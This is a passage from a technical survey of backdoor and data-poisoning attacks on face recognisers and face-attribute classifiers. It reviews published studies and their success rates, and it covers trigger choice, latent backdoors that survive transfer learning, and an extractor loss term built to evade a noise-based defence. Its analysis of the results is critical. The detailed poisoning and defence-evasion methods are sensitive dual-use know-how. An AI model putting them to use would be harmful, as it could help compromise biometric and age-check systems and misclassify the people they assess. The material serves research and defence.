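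Using a backdoored model to correct labels can fail when the images carry the trigger. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, had a backdoored model label new images and then trained on those labels. When the new images were clean, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.81%. When a tenth of them carried the trigger, the rate stayed at 100%, because the model kept giving those images the target label.

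In FairFace, people rechecked only the labels that differed from a model's predictions, which is a sensible way to find honest mistakes. But if someone had poisoned the data, a model trained on it would probably have predicted the poisoned labels, and nobody would have rechecked those images.

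## Network architecture and retraining for another attribute

Someone who poisons a dataset usually can't choose the network that the victim trains on it, but the network's architecture still affects the backdoor. It determines which parts of an image can influence each neuron, whether a faint pattern reaches the later layers, and how much capacity is left to learn the backdoor as well as the attribute. The architecture also matters when someone retrains a backdoored network to classify a different attribute.

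### What each neuron can see

A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, so each of its neurons responds only to a limited patch, called its receptive field. The patch grows from layer to layer. If a layer's filters are k values wide, and neighbouring inputs to that layer lie j pixels apart in the original image, the width of the receptive field grows from r to:

r + (k − 1) · j

VGG-Face, the face recogniser that Liu and colleagues attacked, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its filters are three values wide, and each of its five pooling layers doubles the spacing, in input pixels, between the image regions that neighbouring neurons cover. As a result, a neuron in the first layer depends on a region of 3 by 3 pixels, one in Conv4_1 on 60 by 60, and one in Conv5_2 on 164 by 164. Neurons in FC6 and FC7, the fully connected layers near the output, depend on the whole image.

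Liu and colleagues built backdoors around neurons in several layers of both their face networks. A trigger covering 7% of the image is about 59 pixels square, so it barely fits into the patch that a Conv4_1 neuron covers, and most neurons in that layer receive only part of it or none. Retraining from an early layer was also much slower. The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, so choosing one in FC7, near the output, leaves little to adjust, and the altered model becomes biased. Layers in between gave the best results for both identity and age.

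An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't face this trade-off if the victim trains the whole network, because training can then adjust every layer to the trigger.

Transformers should also loosen the limit on early layers, because they cut the image into patches and let each patch draw on all the others from the first layer. This is an inference from the design, and it is only weak evidence of how often an attack succeeds. Rong and colleagues' relabelling attack worked on a small transformer, though less often than on a ResNet-20, and neither network was classifying faces.

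### Pooling and spread-out triggers

Liu and colleagues blamed max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, for the watermark's poor result on the recogniser. Suppose four neighbouring neurons have outputs of 2, 5, 3 and 1, so the layer passes on 5. A compact trigger that raises the 2 to 9 changes the result to 9, while a faint watermark that raises it to 4 leaves the result at 5. Even if the watermark raises all four values by 1, the result only increases to 6.

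Yet the watermark nearly always worked on the age classifier, which also uses max pooling. The age classifier has three pooling layers and the recogniser has five, which may explain some of the difference.

Pooling evidently does not protect against all spread-out triggers. WaNet warps the whole image, and its attack still succeeded 99% of the time on CelebA's eight attribute classes. In that attack, training could adapt all the network's layers to the pattern, whereas Liu and colleagues left the early layers unchanged. Pooling therefore probably hinders mainly attackers who alter only the later layers of an already trained network.

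### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues ran the same attack on three architectures. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers, ResNet50 adds shortcuts that let information skip layers, and DenseNet feeds each layer's output to many later ones. The triggers were seven things a person can wear: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary tattoo, a filled-in temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors for 3,205 photographs, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one.

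The researchers started from networks already trained to recognise faces, replaced the final layer with one for the ten volunteers, and tuned only the last two layers. Poisoned images, all labelled as the same target person, made up 25% of the training set. There were about 143 poisoned images and 428 clean ones, so the poisoned images outnumbered the target person's clean photographs by more than three to one. The figures below are averages over ten runs, with each volunteer as the target once.

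| Trigger | VGG16: ASR | VGG16: clean accuracy | ResNet50: ASR | ResNet50: clean accuracy | DenseNet: ASR | DenseNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100% | 98% | 98% | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| White tape | 98% | 98% | 95% | 97% | 81% | 94% |
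| Bandana | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 92% | 58% | 89% | 85% | 63% |

Wenger and colleagues write that every object except the earrings succeeded over 90% of the time, but white tape on DenseNet succeeded only 81% of the time. Otherwise, the choice of network made little difference to the attack success rate of those six objects. It made more difference to clean accuracy, which the dots lowered by two points on VGG16, nine on ResNet50 and ten on DenseNet.

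Architecture may not be the only reason. Each network had its own learning rate, and tuning the last two layers updates many more weights in VGG16 than in the other two networks because VGG16 ends in very large fully connected layers.

On VGG16, poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data was enough for every object except the earrings. Chen and colleagues needed a far smaller share, 57 images in 600,000, but the training set here had only a few hundred photographs.

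In a harder test, the researchers mixed the ten volunteers with 65 public figures and chose one of the public figures as the target, but the attacker could supply pictures only of the volunteers. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time. The success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape. In another test, the researchers pasted pictures of sunglasses and a bandana onto the training photographs. Real ones worn by people then activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones did.

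Everyday objects are flawed triggers because similar objects can also activate the backdoor. *Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”* describes a test with 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves and headbands. More than half of them activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor only about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

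The sunglasses caused fewer accidental activations because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the network learned not to identify the target person by glasses alone. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time. Datasets for face attributes contain many people in glasses and hats, so accidental activation should be rarer there. The network would also have to learn a finer distinction, so the attack might need more poisoned images.

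### Why earrings failed

Wenger and colleagues ruled out size as the reason the earrings performed poorly, because tattoos of about the same size worked as triggers. To test the effect of position separately from that of the object, they edited the images to move the earring to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck. They then trained new backdoored models for each position. The VGG16 results are in the main paper, and the others are in the supplementary materials.

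| Trigger and network | On the face: ASR | On the face: clean accuracy | Off the face: ASR | Off the face: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings, VGG16 | 99% | 100% | 69% | 91% |
| Earrings, ResNet50 | 98% | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Earrings, DenseNet | 100% | 93% | 86% | 63% |
| Bandana, VGG16 | 98% | 100% | 72% | 93% |
| Bandana, ResNet50 | 99% | 100% | 88% | 66% |
| Bandana, DenseNet | 98% | 94% | 95% | 64% |
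| Sunglasses, VGG16 | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Sunglasses, ResNet50 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Sunglasses, DenseNet | 95% | 98% | 100% | 82% |

The earring worked well once it was on the face, so the object itself wasn't the problem. The researchers conclude that triggers fail when they aren't on the face. That describes VGG16 well, but on DenseNet the off-face triggers still had attack success rates of 86% to 100%. Those attacks weren't stealthy, though, because clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 82%, which an owner would notice before the attacker used the trigger.

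According to the supplementary materials, accuracy drops because a network that can't use the earring still has to fit the poisoned labels, so it links some features of the poisoned faces to the target person. It then mistakes clean photographs with similar features for the target. Charts of the errors support this explanation, as misclassified clean images tended to be labeled as the target.

Some of the high success rates for triggers off the face must therefore come from these mistakes. On DenseNet, for example, the earrings had a success rate of 85% in the main test, but clean accuracy was only 63%. If all the mistakes went to the target class, the model would assign 47% of images to it without any trigger, made up of the 37% it misclassifies and the target person's own 10%. The correction used earlier for the age classifier would then give a success rate of (0.85 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47),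 or 72%, which is much less impressive but still shows a working trigger.

Wenger and colleagues also mapped which regions of the image influenced the network's decisions. Even the model with the earring backdoor relied mostly on the middle of the face. The networks had learned to recognise people before the attack, which changed only their last two layers, so the earlier layers had little opportunity to become sensitive to ears.

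Position may matter less for a computed trigger. The square that Liu and colleagues optimised worked even on photographs where it missed the face, although the recogniser's own errors accounted for part of that success. Position may also matter differently for other attributes. A hair-colour classifier needs information from outside the middle of the face, and CelebA's 40 attributes include wearing earrings. A trigger on the ears might work well on a network trained from scratch on those labels, but Wenger and colleagues tested only identity.

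### Larger networks

A backdoored network has to learn its ordinary task and an exception to it, and a small network may not have the capacity to learn both. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis tested this on networks that match pictures with captions. They compared how similarly a network represents two unrelated pictures with and without the trigger, and scored the backdoor by how many standard deviations the trigger raised the average similarity. Ordinary pictures had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical. In one backdoored model, pictures with the trigger averaged 0.78, which gave a score of about five.

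The experiment used eight models of each size. The attack never worked on models with 1 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. With 5 million parameters, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

The larger models were also more accurate, so better features may have helped the attack as much as spare capacity did. The pattern also does not hold on every dataset. In Truong and colleagues' tests, NasNet-Mobile was harder to backdoor than the larger NasNet on flowers but easier on CIFAR-10.

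Liu and colleagues' age classifier was very easy to attack despite its small size. It has about 1 million neurons, which can't be compared with the parameter counts above because a network usually has many more parameters than neurons. If the earlier result on model size does carry over to faces, moving to larger age estimators would make backdoors more reliable.

### Complete face recognition systems

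Most current face recognisers compare the numbers a network produces for a face with those stored for enrolled people, rather than choosing a name from a fixed list. Other networks process the photograph first. A detector finds the face and its landmarks, such as the eyes and nose, so that software can straighten the image, and a liveness check rejects printed photographs and other fakes. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether a trigger still works after all these steps.

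One study combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five feature extractors into 20 systems, then put a backdoor into one component at a time. In the main attack, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wears it later passes as the accomplice. Tested alone, backdoored extractors matched up to 100% of pairs made up of the accomplice and another person wearing the trigger.

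For a complete system, Le Roux and colleagues multiply three rates: how well the detector finds faces with the trigger, how many of those faces pass the liveness check, and how many pairs of different people the extractor then matches. These are averages over the systems they tested:

| Backdoored component and trigger | Detected | Passed liveness check | Matched | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
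| Extractor, small patch | 99.2% | 20.3% | 97.6% | 19.7% |
| Extractor, faint stripes | 96.3% | 76.1% | 87.4% | 64.1% |
| Liveness check, glasses | 97.5% | 77.4% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Liveness check, computed pattern | 99.3% | 14.5% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Detector, small patch | 99.9% | 20.4% | 95.3% | 19.4% |
| Detector, faint stripes | 98.9% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 74.8% |

Both extractor attacks in the table used dirty-label poisoning. The patch almost always worked on the extractor, but faces had to pass a liveness check first, which accepted 89.8% of genuine faces without a trigger and only 20.3% with the patch. The check was not designed to detect backdoors, but it apparently classified the pasted patch as a sign of fakery. Faces with the stripes passed far more often, but the stripes cover the whole face and would be hard to produce in front of a real camera.

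In the most successful attack, Le Roux and colleagues trained the detector to report a face wherever the trigger appeared, so the later stages received a picture of the trigger. An unaltered extractor then matched two such pictures because they looked alike. Anyone who checks only the final network for a backdoor would miss this one.

The computed pattern is the closest to Liu and colleagues' triggers. When the researchers tested the liveness-check network alone, the pattern fooled it every time. In the complete system, the check accepted 14.5% of fake faces with the pattern, only slightly more than the 12.4% accepted without it. The researchers suspect that straightening the face destroyed the pattern's fine detail, which fits Pasquini and Böhme's finding that shifting or shrinking a trigger weakens it.

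A test with a beige sticky note gave similarly mixed results. Ten people posed nine times over two days. Up to 70% of pairs were wrongly matched when both photographs were taken on the same day, but only about 20% when they were taken on different days, perhaps because the lighting had changed.

An age check also has to find and straighten the face, and some include a liveness check. An attack on an age check wouldn't need an accomplice, because the classifier gives its answer without comparing the face to another. But the trigger would have to pass these earlier stages. If those stages behaved as they did in the systems tested here, a small patch with a 100% attack success rate on the age classifier alone would work about 20% of the time in the complete system. The 20% figure is only an illustration, since liveness checks differ and all the networks in those systems were convolutional.

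### Turning an age model into a gender model

Few organisations train a large network from scratch. Most download a pretrained one, replace its final layer and retrain only the last layer or two, which is called transfer learning.

Liu and colleagues adapted one of their backdoored age classifiers to predict gender. They had built its backdoor around a neuron in the third convolutional layer, with a trigger that covered 7% of the image at 30% transparency. They replaced the eight age outputs with two for gender and retrained the end of the network, then did the same with the original age classifier, which had no backdoor.

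| Gender model made from | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original age classifier | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Backdoored age classifier | 76.2% | 56.0% |

The trigger lowered the first model's accuracy by 1.9 points and the second's by 20.2. The two models were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so the new owner would have no reason to be suspicious. Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign classifier behaved similarly.

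The attack on the retrained model is disruption, because the attacker could no longer choose the model's answer. The original backdoor led to an age range, which the new model does not output. Liu and colleagues therefore counted the attack as successful if accuracy stayed high without the trigger and fell with it. There is no attack success rate to report because the attack had no target class.

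An accuracy of 56% also leaves open what the wrong answers were. Imagine 100 men and 100 women, all wearing the trigger:

| Pattern of errors | Men classified correctly | Women classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in both directions | 56 | 56 | 56% |
| Almost everyone classified as a woman | 12 | 100 | 56% |

In the first case, the trigger leaves the model little better than random guessing. In the second, it works almost like an ordinary backdoor with "woman" as the target class. Reporting the results separately for men and women would show which case applies. Even in the second case, the attacker would not have chosen the target class, which would depend on how the new owner's training used the damaged features. An attacker could perhaps predict it by retraining a copy of the model on public photographs of men and women, but nobody did that here.

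The attack changed only the layers after the third convolutional layer, so the original and attacked networks process an image identically up to that point. The trigger should therefore excite the chosen neuron just as strongly in the original network, yet that network's performance fell by less than two points. Most of the harm must come from the altered layers between that neuron and the new output. Retraining those layers as well would probably remove most of the harm.

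A backdoor in a feature extractor doesn't always affect a new classifier built on it. Carlini and Terzis classified images with their backdoored networks both by comparing each image with written descriptions of the classes and by training a new final layer on labelled images. The first method was sometimes vulnerable when the second was not, and they did not explain why.

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use the word "backdoor" in a different sense. They overlaid patterns on UTKFace photographs so that the answers of an unaltered image-safety filter revealed a person's race, age group or gender. They did no poisoning or retraining, so their backdoor is not a rule that an attacker planted.

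### Backdoors that wait for a class

An attacker who plans for transfer learning can still control the retrained network's output. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) describe one such method, the latent backdoor, in *Regula Sub-rosa*. The attacker plants it in a network that someone else will adapt, and aims it at a class that the network doesn't yet have. In their example, a company adapts a published face recogniser to identify its staff, including Elon Musk, who wasn't among the original classes. The adapted network then identifies anyone wearing the trigger as Musk.

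An ordinary backdoor links the trigger to a label in the final layer, which the new owner throws away. A latent backdoor links it to the features that an earlier layer produces for the target. Write F(x) for the network's output, F_K(x) for the output of layer K, and φ for the typical output of that layer when the network sees clean pictures of the target. The attacker trains the network to make this total small:

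error of F(x) on the correct label + λ · distance between F_K(A(x, s)) and φ

The first part keeps the network accurate. The second makes the activations for any image with the trigger resemble those for the target from layer K onwards, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker then restores the original final layer, so the target is not among the classes. If the new owner keeps the first K layers and adds the target as a class, the new final layer learns to assign the target's label to φ, and therefore also to images with the trigger.

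Yao and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. They used 3 to 50 pictures of the target, then repeated the attack with one picture.

| New task | ASR | ASR with one picture of the target | Clean accuracy, backdoored source | Clean accuracy, clean source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| 65 faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
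| 520 irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

They describe the clean accuracy as comparable to that of models from a clean source. That holds for three of the tasks, but on faces the error rate rose from 2.6% to 8.2%. The new owner would notice the increase only by adapting a clean network to the same task for comparison.

The iris result is the most relevant to a change of attribute, because the source network recognised faces. The backdoor survived the move from faces to irises only because the attacker had anticipated the change and first retrained the network on irises of people other than the target. Liu and colleagues did not prepare for gender in this way, and their backdoor disrupted the gender classifier's output without letting them control it.

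The face and iris targets were all individual people, not age ranges or genders. An attribute might be easier to target in one respect, because an attacker knows in advance that an age classifier will have a class for adults or that a gender classifier will have one for women. To target a future president, Yao and colleagues had to guess who it would be. When they planted up to three candidates in one network, the attack success rate stayed close to 100%, but with nine it fell to 60%.

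An attribute looks harder to represent with a single φ than one person, whose pictures produce similar features. "60 and over" covers a great variety of faces, and the average of their features might not resemble those of any one face. Classifiers also differ in where they set the boundaries between age ranges, although this matters less for a target at the end of the scale.

Whether the backdoor survives depends on how much of the network the new owner retrains. Yao and colleagues planted the face backdoor in the 14th of 16 layers. When the new owner also retrained any layer before that one, the attack success rate fell to 0%. Planting the backdoor in an earlier layer would protect it, but their method mostly failed there. Published models often come with instructions about which layers to leave unchanged, so the attacker can try to protect the backdoor by recommending which ones not to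 retrain.

Retraining more layers requires more data. Accuracy fell when the researchers did it with their roughly 6,000 photographs of 65 people. Someone building an age or gender classifier usually has more data available, since FairFace alone contains more than 100,000 labelled faces.

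## When the trigger is itself a facial feature

An attacker can use a smile, a hairstyle or thick eyebrows as the trigger instead of adding an object to the face, and none of these looks out of place in a photograph. But the feature may already correlate with the label the attacker wants an attribute classifier to predict. The classifier can then learn the link from unpoisoned data, which makes it hard to tell how much of it the poisoning caused.

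### One attribute as label, another as trigger

In these attacks, the classifier predicts one attribute, the label, and another attribute is the trigger. For example, if the trigger is thick eyebrows, a poisoned age classifier would assign everyone who has them to "60 and over".

A face recogniser that identifies every smiling person as the same employee has clearly learned something false, because a smile is no evidence of who someone is. But glasses, makeup and facial hair are legitimate evidence for an attribute classifier. Clean models relied on facial hair when Sarridis and colleagues drew stubble on pictures of children.

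Sometimes the trigger changes the correct label. A smile can't be the trigger in an attack aimed at the class "smiling", because a smiling face belongs in that class. An age classifier might label a photograph of a 30-year-old "60 and over" after a filter adds wrinkles. That is a mistake if the dataset is labeled with real ages, but it may be correct if the labels are based on how old people look, as in Adience.

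### Glasses in an invented dataset

Imagine 10,000 training photographs in which most people with glasses are over 60:

| | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Under 60 | 400 | 7,600 |

Half of the older people wear glasses, but only one in 20 of the younger ones do. Glasses therefore multiply the odds that someone is 60 or over by ten (0.50 / 0.05), if they are independent of the other signs of age. If a face has a 30% chance of being in the older class based on everything except the glasses, the glasses raise the odds from 3:7 to 30:7, a chance of 81%. For a face with a 1% chance, they raise the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a chance of only 9%.

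A clean classifier that treated glasses as evidence of age would move some people in their fifties into the older class when they put them on, but hardly any children. A working backdoor would move both groups, so faces far from the age boundary are the most informative to test.

Now suppose an attacker adds 100 photographs of younger people in ordinary glasses, labelled "60 and over". The share of glasses-wearers with that label only rises from 71% to 73%, because the data already contains 400 younger glasses-wearers with correct labels. Raising it to 95% would take 6,600 poisoned images. If the attacker instead uses bright red frames that nobody else in the data wears, every image with red frames carries the target label, and 100 of them may be enough. So a common feature already pushes the classifier towards the target class, but it is much harder to turn into a reliable trigger than a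 rare variant of the same feature.

*Color Matters* (2026) found that the colour of an accessory used as a trigger also affects the attack's success. The paper tests attacks on the hair-colour classes black and blond in CelebA, with black or white masks and sunglasses as triggers. The setting is federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model. For each direction of attack, the researchers edited the same photographs, so that only the object and its colour differed.

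### Expressions and filters

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used facial changes as triggers against face recognisers that each identified ten people. Some triggers came from filters in the photo-editing app FaceApp that make a face look older, younger, made-up or smiling. Others were real expressions labelled in CelebA. The researchers had border checks in mind, where officers may ask travellers to remove hats and glasses but seldom give instructions about facial movements such as raising the eyebrows.

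All the attacks used dirty-label poisoning. The filter triggers let one particular person pass as another, while the expression triggers let anyone pass as the target.

| Trigger | ASR, less poisoning | ASR, more poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Young-age filter | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| Makeup filter | 58.3% | 68.4% |
| Smile filter | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| Natural smile | 70% | 90% |
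| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% |

The filter attacks used poisoning levels of 10% and 15%. Sarkar and colleagues give levels of 33% and 50% for the expression attacks, but these appear to be shares of the target person's images. The 10 or 20 poisoned images made up roughly 5% or 9% of the whole training set.

The tests were too small to rank the triggers, even though the success rates look very uneven. Each expression had only ten test images, so the apparent fall for narrowed eyes comes from a single photograph. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%. The filter tests can't have been much larger, since their rates of 94.7%, 89.5% and 68.4% match 18, 17 and 13 successes out of 19.

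The clean photographs in the expression test were apparently expressionless, so the 94% clean accuracy with the natural smile as trigger doesn't measure how well the system would identify ordinary travellers who smile. If the backdoor worked as intended, the system would mistake most of them for the target.

Sarkar and colleagues attacked only identity classifiers. On an age classifier, the old-age filter would push many faces towards an older class even without poisoning, so its raw attack success rate would be a poor measure of the backdoor's effect.

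### Unusual hair and larger smiles

The BAAT attack relies on a rare trigger. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it on a recogniser of 20 people. They used an editing program to give the target person a tall purple hairstyle in 80% of that person's 400 training photographs, and kept the labels correct, which makes this clean-label poisoning. When they used the same program to give other people the hairstyle, the recogniser identified them as the target 78% of the time with one network and 81% with another. A clean-label version of WaNet achieved only 14% and 10%.

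The researchers advise choosing a value of the attribute that rarely appears in the data. If the value is common, correctly labelled people who share it weaken the attack, as the 400 younger people in ordinary glasses do in the invented dataset. Purple hair is rare, so it would probably suit an attack on age. Grey hair would not suit one. If the target class were "60 and over", much of the trigger's effect would come from the real link between grey hair and age. If it were "under 20", almost every grey-haired person in the training set would weaken the attack.

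A trigger can also be an extreme form of a common feature. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors that classify a face as real or computer-generated. They added generated faces with unusually large smiles to the training data, labelled "real". They also added generated faces without the trigger, correctly labelled "fake", so that the detector wouldn't learn to classify everything from their generator as real.

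The researchers measured a smile by dividing the area of the mouth by the area of the face. This ratio was below 0.025 in most ordinary photographs and higher in the poisoned faces. Moderate smiles made a weaker trigger, because ordinary generated faces smile too. Adding a younger look to the trigger reduced the overlap with ordinary faces, since few faces in the data combined a very large smile with an age below 20.

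| Trigger | ASR, moderate smile | ASR, large smile | No-trigger target rate, large-smile attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 86.3% | 97.7% | 0.6% |
| Smile and younger look | 95.1% | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The last column gives results for 1,000 generated faces without the trigger, which show that the detector's ordinary errors explain almost none of the attack's success. The poisoning rate was 2.78%. The 22 people surveyed judged 14% of the images with the smile to be poisoned and 9% of those with both changes, compared with 61% of those with a white square.

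Han and colleagues could combine the two features freely because neither determines whether a photograph is real. In an age classifier, the younger look would change the attribute being predicted.

### Accessories and pairs of people

How well a natural trigger works also depends on whom the attacker wants misidentified, and as whom. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven real accessories. Their attacker adds faint noise to some of the target person's training photographs. The noise makes the network's internal response to those photographs resemble its response to one other person, the source, wearing the accessory. The accessory never appears in the training data, and every label stays correct.

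The table gives the results for sunglasses with the most effective version of the attack, which altered 10% of the target person's photographs. The stronger noise could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, and the fainter noise by up to 8.

| Source and target | ASR, fainter noise | ASR, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 as person 7 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Person 2 as person 0 | 0% | 99.4% |
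| Person 4 as person 3 | 48.9% | 98.6% |
| Person 6 as person 8 | 21.8% | 98.3% |
| Person 9 as person 5 | 51.4% | 97.8% |

Success depended heavily on the pair of people with the fainter noise, but hardly at all with the stronger. The best accessory also varied by pair. With the fainter noise, a face mask worked 94% of the time for one pair, a fake beard 71%, and a sticker never. For another pair, the beard worked 98% of the time, the sticker 65%, and the mask 59%. These figures are unstable, though. When person 9 posed as person 5 in sunglasses, one test gave a success rate of 51% and a second with the same stated settings gave 25%.

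One explanation Dao and colleagues offer is that sunglasses help the attack more if they hide the features the network uses to recognise the source person. They compared two source people with the same target. The attack success rate was 99% for the person whom a clean network already had trouble recognising in sunglasses, and 87% for the other.

The target person may also already have something resembling the trigger. One volunteer wore black glasses in most of the training photographs, and the network misidentified another volunteer in sunglasses as this person 26% of the time, even with no attack and no sunglasses in the training data. In a related test, the researchers added 23 photographs of the target person in sunglasses, which raised the rate to 62%. They then removed the 34 target photographs that the network represented most like the source person in sunglasses. After retraining,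 the rate was 6%, compared with 70% when they removed 34 random photographs instead.

In an age classifier, faces in the older ranges would often resemble the volunteer with black glasses. An attacker who wants the classifier to label people in glasses as over 60 would start with an advantage, and some of the measured successes would occur even without poisoning.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026), the later version of the study, expanded the recogniser to 100 people and improved the attack. With 30 altered photographs, 0.29% of the training set, the attack using real sunglasses succeeded 99% of the time, even when the victim retrained the whole network. A dirty-label attack that pasted a picture of the sunglasses onto training photographs succeeded only 17% of the time. The researchers argue that a network that has memorised one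 fixed picture is bad at recognising real sunglasses, because their appearance varies with light and angle. They tested only one randomly chosen pair of people for each accessory, so this version doesn't show whether the improved attack still depends on which two people are chosen.

### FIDA: eyebrows, lips, glasses and beards

*FIDA*, published in August 2026, provides the most direct evidence on attributes. Its attacker supplies a feature extractor trained on unlabelled photographs (self-supervised learning). The victim keeps the extractor unchanged and trains a small classifier on top of it with clean, labelled faces. The attacker alters none of the victim's data, so the poisoning rate in that data is zero.

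The attacker starts from a clean extractor f and retrains a copy, f′, on about 25,000 face photographs, together with ten reference pictures from the target class. Write x for an ordinary face, T(x) for the same face with the trigger, r for a reference picture and r′ for a slightly altered copy of it. Let sim be a measure of how similar two outputs of the extractor are. Training makes this total small:

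−sim(f′(T(x)), f′(r)) − sim(f′(r′), f(r)) − sim(f′(x), f(x)) + sim(f′(T(x) + noise), f′(T(x)))

The first term makes faces with the trigger resemble the reference pictures. The second and third keep the reference pictures and ordinary faces close to where the clean extractor put them, which preserves accuracy. The fourth makes the output for a face with the trigger change sharply when someone adds random noise to the image, in order to evade defences that look for suspiciously stable outputs. Filtering the images with SymND, one such defence, made no difference to the attack success rate when the fourth term was included, but reduced it from 99.65% to 1.20% when the term was left out.

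This attack resembles Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, but it targets an attribute instead of a person. The variety of faces within a class didn't prevent it, because the attacker only needs to move faces with the trigger to one region of feature space that the victim's classifier will assign to that class. Ten pictures were enough to find such a region.

The researchers tested race and age classification on the UTKFace dataset and emotion classification on the RAF-DB dataset. The trigger was a pair of thickened, dark grey eyebrows that a program drew on each face.

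| Task | Clean accuracy, clean extractor | Clean accuracy, backdoored extractor | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, five classes | 76.3% | 76.9% | 99.8% |
| Age, seven ranges | 63.6% | 62.3% | 99.9% |
| Emotion, seven classes | 66.2% | 66.7% | 99.1% |

These rates include faces that already belong to the target class. When the researchers removed the term linking the trigger to the target, the attack success rate on race was still 45%. Many of those successes were presumably correct answers or ordinary mistakes. But the full attack succeeded 99.6% of the time in a separate test on race that left out faces in the target class.

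The attack's strength varied with the trigger and the network. In race classification, the red-lips trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time, glasses 96.1% and a beard 81.9%. The researchers think the beard was harder to learn because it covers a larger and more variable area. With the eyebrow trigger, the rate dropped to 84.7% on a VGG-16 network and 80.0% with a different method of self-supervised learning. Strong blur and JPEG compression also weakened the attack considerably. The triggers were all digital, so the experiments didn't test how well real makeup or a real beard would work.

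The comparison of the four triggers covers only race, so it can't show how well glasses or a beard would work as triggers for age or gender, where a clean classifier would already use them as evidence.

In one other test the researchers did check a clean model with the trigger. They used the extractor to search a collection for faces similar to a given photograph. When that photograph carried the trigger, the first result belonged to the target group 11.7% of the time with the clean extractor and 55.8% with the backdoored one. Using the correction from the age experiments, with the clean model's rate as the baseline, the backdoor converted about half of the remaining cases:

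(0.558 − 0.117) / (1 − 0.117) = 0.50

The same control on age, with glasses as the trigger, would be more useful for attribute classifiers.

### Race groups and accidental activation

An attack could work better on some groups than on others, for instance if thickened eyebrows stand out more on some faces. *FIDA* tested this with White as the target class. The attack success rate for the other four groups in UTKFace ranged from 99.08% to 99.74%, which the paper concludes is not a pronounced difference.

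That is a fair description of this trigger, but when an attack almost never fails, its success rate can't differ much between groups. The beard failed on 18% of images, so it would be a more revealing test, especially since the program adapts the beard's colour to each face.

The backdoor didn't noticeably widen the existing gaps in accuracy either. The mixed group "Others" had by far the lowest clean accuracy, 27.9% with the clean extractor and 27.1% with the backdoored one, a difference of three of the group's 351 images.

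A backdoor can harm some groups more than others even if its attack success rate is similar in all of them, because natural features resembling the trigger may be more common in some groups. Let a be the share of a group's members who naturally have such a feature, and c the share of those people who activate the backdoor. The backdoor then accidentally misclassifies a × c of the group. Suppose the attack success rate is 99% in two groups, and naturally thick, dark eyebrows activate the backdoor half the time. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second have such eyebrows, the backdoor would accidentally misclassify 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second.

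The researchers point out that eyebrow appearance, lip colour, glasses and facial hair vary with age, culture and gender expression, so some people may resemble a trigger unintentionally. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

Clean accuracy gives only a rough idea of the scale of accidental activation. With the glasses trigger, it was 0.8 points lower than with the clean extractor, or about 38 of the 4,741 test faces. Widespread accidental activation would probably have lowered it further. But most of the errors could be in a small group, and improvements elsewhere could hide them. A direct test would compare the no-trigger target rate for people with and without natural glasses, within each group, on both the clean and the backdoored model.

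Dao and colleagues measured accidental activation for identity in the first version of their study. They tested the source person wearing objects that looked like the trigger, and other people wearing the real trigger.

| Trigger | ASR | Source person in a similar object | Other people in the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 98.7% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Sunglasses | 97.5% | 0.7% | 13.9% |

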